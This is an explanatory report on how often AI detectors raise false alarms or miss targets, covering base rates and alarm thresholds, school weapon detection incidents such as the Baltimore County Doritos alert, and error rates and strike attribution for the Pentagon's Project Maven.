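Pollanen applied this to the tools that US courts use to assess more than a million defendants a year. In most places, police arrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent offence before trial. At a 3% arrest rate, a tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of its "high risk" labels to be right. Published evidence suggests that current tools have ratios of 2 to 6, so only 6% to 16% of the labels would be right.

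Developers often respond to poor results by recalibrating, or rescaling the scores to match observed frequencies. Pollanen proves that this can't improve the likelihood ratio if the rescaling keeps everyone in the same order, because the corresponding threshold still flags the same people. Recalibration might correct a score from 90% to 5%, but it doesn't help the tool separate dangerous people from harmless ones. Raising the threshold can improve alarm precision, but only to the extent that the highest scores single out the dangerous cases.

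The base rate can change which of two detectors is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images, including an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the alarms from one detector, AIDE-ProGAN, would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's. The ensemble's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times higher, and the published figures imply that it caught only about 6% more AI-generated images.

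### Many frames from many cameras

The scanner checks each visitor once, but a security camera checks the same scene repeatedly. If each check has a chance q of causing a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

Suppose a camera analyses one frame a second and wrongly flags one harmless frame in 10,000. The chance of at least one false alarm is 30% in an hour and 99.98% in a day. A building with 100 such cameras would average 864 wrongly flagged frames a day. To reduce that to one a day, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only one frame in 8.64 million.

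Checking many details about each person has a similar effect. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that compares 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited and purchases made, with a list of suspicious ones. Each fact has a 0.5% chance of matching by coincidence, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches. The chance that 15 particular facts all match is about 3 in 10^35, but any 15 of the 1,000 can trigger a flag, and an innocent person has five matches on average. In a city of a million innocent people, about 0.02%, or 226 people, would be flagged.

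These calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors in successive video frames aren't. If a coat on a hook looks like a rifle in one frame, it will probably look like a rifle in the next. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue that a car's detector makes false detections when particular stationary features are in view from a particular angle, so the errors persist for as long as the car has that view.

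Persistent errors bunch wrongly flagged frames together without changing their average number. The building's 864 frames might come from nine incidents that last about a minute and a half each. The chance of a day with no false alarms is then higher than the formula gives. Pollanen writes that dependence between people makes at least one false alert more likely, but if each person's own chance of a false alert stays the same, dependence makes it less likely. If everyone's results always matched, the chance of any false alert would be only q, the same as for one person.

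*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* reports a test of a fire detector that wrongly flagged 19.4% of harmless still images. When any single frame could set off the alarm, the detector gave false alarms on 13 of 25 harmless video clips, or 52%. The higher rate for clips suggests that checking more frames produces more false alarms. But if each frame had an independent 19.4% chance of error, a clip of only 20 frames would have a 99% chance of a false alarm, and 12 clips had none. Errors within a clip therefore seem to be correlated. The still images and the clips came from different collections, so this comparison is only rough.

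Repeated detections are also weaker evidence when errors persist from frame to frame. If errors were independent, the camera that wrongly flags one frame in 10,000 would wrongly flag three given frames in a row with a probability of one in a trillion. If each false detection has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the probability is about one in 12,000. Requiring several frames to agree therefore removes brief errors much better than lasting ones.

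The same mistake can make a system dismiss a real object. Motro and Ghosh describe a car that a laser-based detector missed for three frames, although it was still there. If a tracking program started with a 99.9% probability that the car existed, and treated each miss as an independent error with a 5% chance of happening, that probability would fall to 11%. If the program instead assumed that misses tend to persist, the probability would still be 87.5%.

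### When is an alarm worth raising?

Whether the threshold is too low depends on how much harm a false alarm and a miss each cause, which can include injury, fear, lost time and lost money. Low alarm precision alone doesn't prove that it is too low.

Let p be the probability that an input is dangerous, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Raising an alarm then costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and staying silent costs p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when:

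p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives this threshold step by step, drawing on *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. It can therefore be right to act on something that is probably harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

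Suppose missing an armed person at the building does 10,000 units of harm on average. If each alarm makes a guard take a second look, a false alarm might do 1 unit of harm, and the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. If each alarm brings armed police, a false alarm might do 1,000 units of harm, because it disrupts the building and someone could get hurt. The threshold is then 1,000/11,000, or about 9%. The average alarm has a 0.095% chance of being real, which is more than nine times the threshold for a second look but about a hundredth of the threshold for police.

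| Policy | Daily cost of false alarms | Daily cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scanner | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A second look at every alarm | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Armed police for every alarm | 100,000 | 50 | 100,050 |

With the same threshold and errors, a scanner is well worth using if a guard checks each alarm but far worse than no scanner if police do. The table assumes that the check never misses a gun, and it uses the average chance of danger across all alarms. To set the threshold exactly, an operator would need the chance of danger at scores just above it, which is lower than the average.

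The formula requires a true probability, but even a well-calibrated score becomes wrong when the base rate changes. Elkan shows how to correct for this, provided that dangerous inputs and harmless inputs each look the same as before. The correction multiplies the classifier's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. If half of a detector's training images contained weapons, a score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. At an entrance where one person in 100,000 is armed, the odds become 99 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.1%.

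Correct decisions also have costs in practice. For example, police may respond to a correct alarm too late to prevent all the harm. Ling and Sheng therefore subtract the cost of the correct decision from the cost of the corresponding error. C_miss then includes only the harm that an alarm would have prevented. If police could prevent only half the harm of an attack, C_miss would fall to 5,000 and the threshold for calling them would rise from 9% to 17%.

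### When many false alarms are acceptable

The best argument for tolerating many false alarms is that a miss can be catastrophic. Ling and Sheng point out that letting a terrorist carry a bomb onto a flight is far worse than searching an innocent passenger. If a miss is more than about 100,000 times as bad as a search, and one person in 100,000 is dangerous, then the base rate alone justifies a search, and guards with no scanner should search everyone. With the building's scanner, though, only about one in 2 million of the people who don't set off the alarm is armed, so searching them too would make sense only if a miss were more than about 2 million times as bad as a search.

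This argument can justify a very low threshold, but false alarms rise steeply as the target for missed fires gets stricter. With the better of Sandireddy's detectors and the best merging rule, cutting misses from about 5% to 1% raised the false-alarm rate from 1.2% to 6.7%. If one image in 10,000 showed a fire, a million images would contain 100 fires. Meeting the stricter target would mean detecting four more of them and adding about 55,000 false alarms, or nearly 14,000 for each extra detection. That could be worthwhile if an operator can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds and a missed fire could destroy a town, but not if each alarm sent out a fire engine or if the camera would have detected the same fire a minute later.

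The argument also assumes that people keep responding to alarms. Axelsson expected a security officer to ignore them once only 2% were real, in which case the extra detections would prevent nothing. The argument fails, too, if a false alarm could itself be catastrophic, for instance if a mistaken missile warning led a government to launch missiles.

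## What has happened where AI looks for weapons?

Many American schools use real versions of the gun scanner imagined in the last section. Some run software on their security cameras to look for guns in plain view. Others put scanners at entrances to find weapons in bags or under clothes. No federal agency tracks how many schools use these systems, according to *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026). Omnilert, which sells camera software, puts its own total at more than 600 schools, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*.

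### Kenwood High School

Baltimore County, Maryland, bought Omnilert's software in 2023 and had it running in all its public schools by spring 2024. The software searches video frames for people and the objects around them. If it finds something that looks like a gun, Omnilert's staff check the image and forward it to the school district. Safety staff in the district's central office confirm the alert and call the police, or cancel it. Principals and some police officers receive the same messages, but only for their information.

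On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends for a ride home after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos, and the software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. Most of this timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The 7:21 entry comes from the students' later legal complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

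| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a county police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

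The police arrived 17 minutes after one of their own sergeants had helped to cancel the alert. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, gives the complaint's account of what followed. At least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports instead that officers detained all four but searched only one. The officers found no gun.

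Omnilert and the district both said at the time that the system had worked as intended, because its job is to raise possible threats for people to check. That fairly describes what the district's reviewers did in the first two minutes, but the classifier had raised a false alarm and Omnilert's staff had approved it. The reviewers corrected both errors, and the principal then acted on the original alert without knowing about the correction.

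### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving complaints about the system, and the Baltimore Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it as a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. On a phone, zooming in on the student's hand could hide the text saying the alert had been canceled. The principal noticed that text only after watching the video, trying to reach the safety staff, and hearing from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

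The district told investigators that it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it provided no attendance logs. The inspector general recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format.

UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, adds that the principal acknowledged in a message to the school's officer that the object might not be a weapon. If so, that doubt was gone by the time the police arrived.

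It is unclear what the classifier reacted to. The inspector general concluded that it was the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, not the bag. Allen was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. In The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, an Omnilert spokesman instead blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The company could test these explanations by editing the image, for example by removing only the bag, and checking whether the classifier's score fell. If the hand alone caused the alarm, a phone or a wallet in the same grip could cause another, and training the software to recognise snack bags wouldn't help much.

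People also disagreed about the image. The Omnilert spokesman said it still looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it wasn't one. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips. According to the complaint, the three officials who cancelled the alert recognised the bag too. Omnilert has declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

The alert had a confidence score of 90%, according to the complaint. Raising Omnilert's threshold slightly would have prevented it only if the threshold was already close to 90%. Scores from the frames just before and after would show whether the classifier was consistently wrong about the scene or its score had briefly jumped, as happened with the unstable hillside camera in fog.

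Allen and his friends are Black, and Allen's grandfather believes that race was a factor. The inspector general found no bias, saying that the software analyzes moving objects and doesn't use race or gender. This is weak evidence that the software is unbiased, because a classifier can make more errors with one group of people even if race isn't an input, for instance if it learned from too few pictures of dark-skinned hands. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be a better test. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have alerted the police if the students had been white, which testing the software couldn't answer.

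### Are 99% of the alerts false?

The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras on the system, more than the roughly 7,000 the district had given. The cameras had produced thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the students, in their lawsuit, treat this as a finding that more than 99% of alerts were false.

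That may be close to the truth, but it doesn't follow from the inspector general's figure. An alert about a real gun might not need a call to the police, for example if the gun belonged to an officer on duty, and staff might call the police about an object that turns out to be harmless. Calculating alarm precision would require counting how many alerts showed real guns.

In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer puts the county's false alarms at 12 a day. Spread over 9,500 cameras, that is about one per camera every two years. The classifier's own rate is probably higher, because Omnilert's staff presumably reject some detections before the district sees them.

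### The students' lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board, the principal, the district's head of school safety, and police officers. No court has ruled on their allegations, some of which go further than the inspector general's findings. They allege that the principal overrode the cancellation, but the inspector general found that she had overlooked it. They also allege that the responding officers had a picture of Allen with the bag but didn't look at it before drawing their guns, and that the principal and the school's officer later joked about the incident in text messages.

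The students want damages and a court order to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. Better training and protocols would change how people handle alerts, but they wouldn't necessarily make the classifier more accurate.

Omnilert apologised to the students and said it would respond in court. It also said its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. That justifies a low threshold if a false alarm takes only a minute of a reviewer's time. But at Kenwood, the alert also went to people outside the review, and one of them set off an armed response without the reviewers' agreement.

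The district still uses the software in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

### A second alert in the county, and a clarinet in Florida

A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, on a Friday at around 5 p.m., another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. In Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025), the principal says a police supervisor requested a search as a precaution. Staff moved students to a safe area while officers searched the school. The officers found no weapon.

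The police and the school haven't publicly identified the object the camera flagged, so it is hard to say what went wrong. The classifier probably made a mistake, although a search that finds nothing doesn't prove there was no gun. It is also unclear whether the district's reviewers validated the alert or the police searched without waiting for them. If the reviewers couldn't tell what the object was, a search may have been the right decision. Officers at Parkville were also looking for an object in a building and didn't point guns at a particular student.

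Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into a "code red" lockdown after AI software flagged a student's clarinet as a weapon. The school's cameras run software from ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company that trained its classifier on images of more than 100 types of firearm. According to Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, ZeroEyes' analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before the company notifies a school or the police. Both the classifier and the human check appear to have failed, so the notification process, which worked as designed, delivered a false alarm.

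The principal's message asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. This suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like a gun. If so, the mistake is easier to understand, and the student's posture contributed to the alarm, as the inspector general believed it did in the Kenwood case.

ZeroEyes' reviewers may have very little time to check an image. Undark describes a process in which the software captures an image, a person validates it and an alert goes to the police, reportedly all in less than five seconds. In a real shooting, every second of delay could lead to more deaths, but a few more seconds might be enough for a reviewer to tell a clarinet from a rifle.

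### The gun that no camera saw

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. The school was using Omnilert, which raised no alarm.

After the Kenwood incident, a Baltimore County councilman who wanted the software reviewed pointed out that the same system had missed the Nashville gun, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. Omnilert told Undark that the Nashville student hadn't brandished the gun in view of any camera running its software. The classifier never had an image of the gun to score, so a lower threshold couldn't have helped, and the two cases don't illustrate a trade-off between false alarms and missed guns.

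Omnilert has since advised schools to run the software on every suitable camera. This would reduce blind spots but produce more false alarms, roughly in proportion to the number of cameras added. The software still wouldn't find a gun in a backpack. Critics of Antioch's security told Undark that a traditional metal detector, which the school didn't have, would probably have found the gun there.

### Laptops at the door

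Evolv, a Massachusetts company, makes walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic sensors and AI software to look for concealed weapons. Baltimore City, whose school system is separate from Baltimore County's, has installed them in 27 high schools. In January 2026, school officials told a city council committee that the scanners process about 14,000 entries each morning and that roughly 30% trigger an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts a morning.

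CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that nearly all the alerts were for items such as laptops, cans and drink containers. Officials said the scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun so far in the current one. WCBM, a Baltimore radio station, attributes the figures of 14,000 entries and 30% to a pilot programme, so they may not reflect everyday use.

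These false alarms come from the scanners' high error rate as well as the rarity of weapons. The imaginary scanner in the last section wrongly flagged 1% of harmless people, while these scanners flag about 30%. Even if they caught every weapon, an armed student would be only 3.3 times as likely to trigger an alert as an unarmed one. If one student in 10,000 carried a weapon, at most about one alert in 3,000 would be real.

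An earlier trial in six of the city's schools had similar results. The scanners made more than 73,000 scans and raised alerts on more than 17,500 of them, or about 24%. Staff found ten weapons. Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools* puts this at 1% of alerts, but ten in 17,500 is about 0.06%.

Guards who searched 24% of students at random would find about 24% of the weapons on average. To show that the scanner did better when it found ten weapons, the schools would need to know how many others passed through without an alert.

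The school system's chief of staff told the committee that the scanners seem to act as a deterrent, since they find so few weapons. They may, but they would also find few weapons if they missed some or if few students carried them in the first place. Comparing weapon incidents inside the schools before and after the installation would help distinguish these explanations.

A false alarm at a school entrance is far less serious than an armed police response. A member of staff looks in the bag of the student, who then walks on. Some districts have made these checks faster. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, students hold their laptops above their heads as they walk through, so that staff can see what set off the scanner.

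### The Utica stabbing and the FTC's action

In 2022, an Evolv scanner at a high school in Utica, New York, missed a hunting knife in a student's backpack. Police say the student later stabbed a classmate with the knife. After officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, it had a 50% false alarm rate.

The school eventually replaced the scanners with traditional metal detectors. The victim sued the city, the school district and Evolv.

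The Utica stabbing became part of the FTC's case against Evolv in November 2024. The agency alleged that the company had deceived customers about how reliably its scanners detect weapons. It said the scanners in several schools had missed weapons while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. WMAR-2 News' *Weapons detection system eyed by Baltimore City Schools accused of over-promising* reports that Evolv had already changed the goal stated in its marketing from "weapons-free zones" to "safer zones" after critical reports by IPVM, a group that researches the surveillance industry.

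Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars the company from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts. It doesn't set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate for Evolv's scanners.

Only five of the 65 districts that could cancel asked to, according to Evolv. Most may have been satisfied, but some may have kept scanners they had doubts about because they had no replacement ready or because removing the scanners would alarm parents.

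### Looking for guns with Wi-Fi

In November 2026, news outlets reported that Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had switched off Wi-AI, a weapons detector from CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. Wi-AI works without cameras or a walk-through gate. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry change the way radio waves bounce around, and a classifier looks for patterns it associates with concealed weapons.

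*Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. Metal objects may affect radio waves much as a gun does. If so, the sensor limits how well any classifier can tell them apart. CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" but gave no details in the statement TechSpot quotes.

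The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said the system fell far short. Even 95% might not have been enough, because if it meant wrongly flagging 5% of unarmed students, a school of 1,000 would get about 50 false alarms every morning.

The classifier failed in this case, but the trial served its purpose. CurvePoint described Hempfield as a test site and said it isn't currently supporting any operational use of the technology. The school will get its money back and still has the walk-through detector it was using before.

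### Weapons found, and figures not published

AI detectors have found real guns. Blad reports that Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old student on 6 March 2026 after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in his backpack. Undark describes a similar arrest in January 2025 after an Evolv scanner found a loaded gun. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms. Any of these guns might have killed someone, although a metal detector might have found some of them too.

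There is little or no evidence that an AI detector has prevented a school shooting, according to Undark. School shootings are rare, so prevention would be hard to show even if the detectors worked well. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who has studied camera-based gun detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but researchers don't yet know how well they perform in the real world.

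Jacobs reports that ZeroEyes has released little data on its detection accuracy, its false-alarm rate or the threats it has confirmed. The company says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but the total includes fake ones. Seminole County, the district where the clarinet caused a lockdown, pays $250,000 for the service and declined to say whether the service has ever stopped a real threat.

Omnilert has advertised that its software distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. The claim includes no error rate, and the figures on Baltimore County's alerts came from the inspector general.

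Evolv said its scanners checked 350 million people in 2022 and detected 176,000 weapons, or about one for every 2,000 people. Louisville Public Media (2023) notes that nobody had independently tested the company's claims. Evolv's figures don't include the number of false alarms or missed weapons, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of alerts were real or what share of weapons the scanners detected.

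## How often does AI misidentify military targets, and which wrong strikes was its fault?

Military targeting software has a harder task than school camera software, which only looks for guns. It may have to tell a missile launcher from a truck, and a mistake can get the truck's driver killed. The public figures on how often such software makes mistakes come from a few tests, most of them years old. These figures can't show whether a classifier caused a particular wrong strike. That depends on what data the classifier received, what it reported and what people did next.

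Most of the evidence concerns Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes Maven's target-recognition models, which mark objects in images, from Maven Smart System, a software platform built by the American company Palantir. The platform maps the models' detections alongside many other kinds of information, and staff can use it to choose a target, compare the available weapons and order a strike. A recognition model can mistake a truck for a launcher, and the platform can pass on a mistake that someone else made years earlier, so a report that "Maven" contributed to a wrong strike could refer to either the models or the platform.

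### Early trials of Project Maven

Defense One (December 2017) reported on one of Maven's first trials, at an undisclosed place in the Middle East. The software labelled people, cars and types of building in video from a small drone. It was right about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% of the time just over a week into the trial, after a handful of software updates. The errors that developers removed so quickly probably came from differences between the training footage and the local scenery.

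*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that US special forces in Somalia at first found the Maven software useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it with a contractor's help. During one live raid, it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

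An oversensitive classifier can still be useful if the person watching the screen can dismiss a wrong detection at a glance. It becomes dangerous when that person can't tell that a detection is wrong, or doesn't look.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an article in The Intercept, also reports from Manson's book that the first generation of Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions.

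### The Air Force's missile test

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles, as reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well under ideal conditions, when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing at an angle. The testers then had it find several missiles in data from another sensor, which pointed almost straight down. Simpson said the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but gave its answers with 90% confidence.

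Accounts of this test usually attribute the drop in accuracy to the viewing angle, but the sensor and the number of missiles also changed, so the test can't show how much the angle contributed. It is also unclear whether a wrong answer meant a missed missile, a missile reported where there was none, or the wrong type of missile.

The gap between the program's confidence and its accuracy is more worrying than the low accuracy. The new data differed from the data it was trained on, and its confidence was no longer a reliable sign of whether it was right. An operator who ignored every answer below 80% confidence would probably still have accepted most of the wrong ones.

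Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Militaries often have plenty of overhead pictures of an object and very few from other angles. A carmaker with this problem can film more pedestrians, but an air force can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. Some developers therefore train on artificial images made from real ones.

### The Army's exercise

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. After the October 2021 exercise, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps' work on AI targeting, described a recent test with satellite images. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, AI alone scored 44%, people alone scored about 85%, and people scored over 95% when the AI pointed them to places worth checking. Using both also cut the time needed from more than 320 minutes to about an hour.

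The magazine calls the figures for AI alone and people alone "precision", which would normally mean alarm precision. But O'Callaghan's own words about the 95% concern the ability to "identify what to look for", which sounds more like a detection rate. The difference matters a great deal. Suppose an area contains 100 missile launchers, and two programs search it. These numbers are invented:

| | Places marked | Launchers among them | Alarm precision | Detection rate |
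|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 200 | 88 | 44% | 88% |
| Program B | 50 | 44 | 88% | 44% |

Analysts who check program A's marks can throw out the 112 false ones, leaving a list that consists almost entirely of launchers, but if they check only program B's marks, they can find at most 44 of the 100 launchers.

O'Callaghan said that an analyst no longer searched 700 square kilometres of imagery but checked what the computer presented. If analysts looked nowhere else, they couldn't find targets the AI had missed. A 44% detection rate for the AI would then have limited the team to 44% as well, yet the team reached 95%. Assuming all three results are the same kind of rate, the Army's AI was therefore probably more like program A, with 56% of its detections false and people removing most of the false ones. The 95% would then mean that few wrong targets remained on the list. It wouldn't show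 how many real targets the AI had missed.

Read this way, the test is also a fairly good argument for checking AI detections by hand. The software raised more false alarms than correct detections, yet the team made fewer errors than people working alone and took about a fifth of the time. The test is less reassuring about what would happen if people stopped checking.

### Deserts, weather and camouflage

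Maven scored better in a later comparison. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Maven was trained mostly on data from deserts, and its success rate dropped in other surroundings.

Soldiers also noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the corps developed the system. The algorithm still worked, and the soldiers and developers soon improved it for a wider range of conditions.

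A model trained on vehicles on bare sand should perform worse with snow or camouflage, although neither source gives a figure for either. Snow changes the background, which the MSTAR experiments showed a classifier may rely on. Camouflage hides a vehicle's outline, so it should mostly cause misses. Decoys and civilian vehicles shaped like launchers are probably the greater risk for false alarms.

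### Why the percentages can't be compared

Here are the published results side by side:

| Test | Result | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's first trial, 2017 | About 60% right, then about 80% | Labels for people, cars and buildings in drone video |
| First Maven models in new terrain | Below 30%, at times below 10% | "Detection accuracy", with no definition |
| Air Force test, disclosed in 2021 | About 25% right, 90% confident | Missiles seen by a different sensor from a new angle |
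| Army test, 2021 | 44% for AI, about 85% for people, over 95% together | Probably alarm precision on satellite images |
| Maven against analysts, undated | About 60% for AI, 84% for people | Objects correctly identified |

Maven may have improved between 2017 and the later test even though it scored 60% in both, because the tests differed. Telling a person from a car in drone video is a different task from finding military equipment in the pictures that 18th Airborne Corps analysts study. The tests also used different versions of the software in different places, and some counted the share of detections that were right while others may have counted the share of objects found.

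Comparisons within a single test are more useful, because people and software presumably worked on similar material. People clearly outperformed the AI in both such tests. A single percentage still can't show the whole difference, because the Army could have raised the AI's 44% by accepting only its highest scores, but the AI would then have missed more targets.

Newer error rates are hard to find. CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but its evidence is about productivity rather than how often the software is wrong. In those exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 Iraq war.

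Today's recognition models are probably much better than those of 2021, given how well the best general models did on the LAION-C distortion test. But those models learn from web pictures, and nobody has a comparable collection of pictures of enemy launchers under trees. Manson told NPR (2026) of a claim that the military can control AI's capacity for error fairly well, and said the claim needs continual testing.

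The number of mistakes depends on the number of decisions as well as the error rate. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to use the system to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 95% of those were right, 50 an hour would be wrong. Some of those errors would be failures to strike real targets, and others would be strikes on the wrong thing.

### Barisha, 2019

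Test results show that AI classifiers misidentify targets, but they don't show that such an error caused any particular strike. Attributing a strike to misidentification by AI requires evidence that a classifier misread its input in that case.

On an October night in 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home from an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, describes Maven's role using Manson's book. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

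The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

The evidence that the three men were civilians comes from Barakat and from NPR, which interviewed him and later investigated the strike. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR's investigation and never released the results.

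Even if Barakat's account is true, the classifier may not have made a mistake. On the published account, it detected a vehicle, and there was a vehicle. Civilians and fighters can drive the same kind of van, so pictures of the outside may not show who is inside. Someone concluded that this vehicle was a threat, and nothing published so far suggests that the conclusion came from Maven. If the software did label it as an enemy vehicle, that would be a misidentification. To find out, an investigator would need the label and score that Maven produced, and a record of what else the commander knew.

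Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a public register of AI incidents, takes a similar view. It classifies the strike as a case of people using AI as a tool, and the only action it attributes to Maven is detecting the vehicle.

Maven may still have contributed to the deaths by correctly detecting a vehicle that the human observers had missed. Without that detection, the commander might not have ordered the mistaken attack. If so, a more accurate classifier wouldn't have saved the two men, because it would have detected the vehicle too.

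### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Single strikes like this one are hard to judge because so much about them is secret, so Shabibi also looked at a whole campaign. Maven arrived at a US special forces base in Somalia in December 2017, and Airwars had records of alleged US strikes there since 2007. The figures below compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The strikes and deaths are Airwars' counts as Bot Mutiny reports them, and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

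| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for about 19.

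Only the smaller part could reflect worse target identification, and the evidence for it is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Even if the risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap at least this large between the two rates would occur by chance roughly three times in ten.

The bigger problem is that US policy changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike wouldn't harm civilians. The administration loosened them, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without AI.

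The date Maven arrived also doesn't show when people started using it. Kraus writes that special operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first. If so, the two years "after Maven" include time when it was switched off. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and according to the investigation, it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

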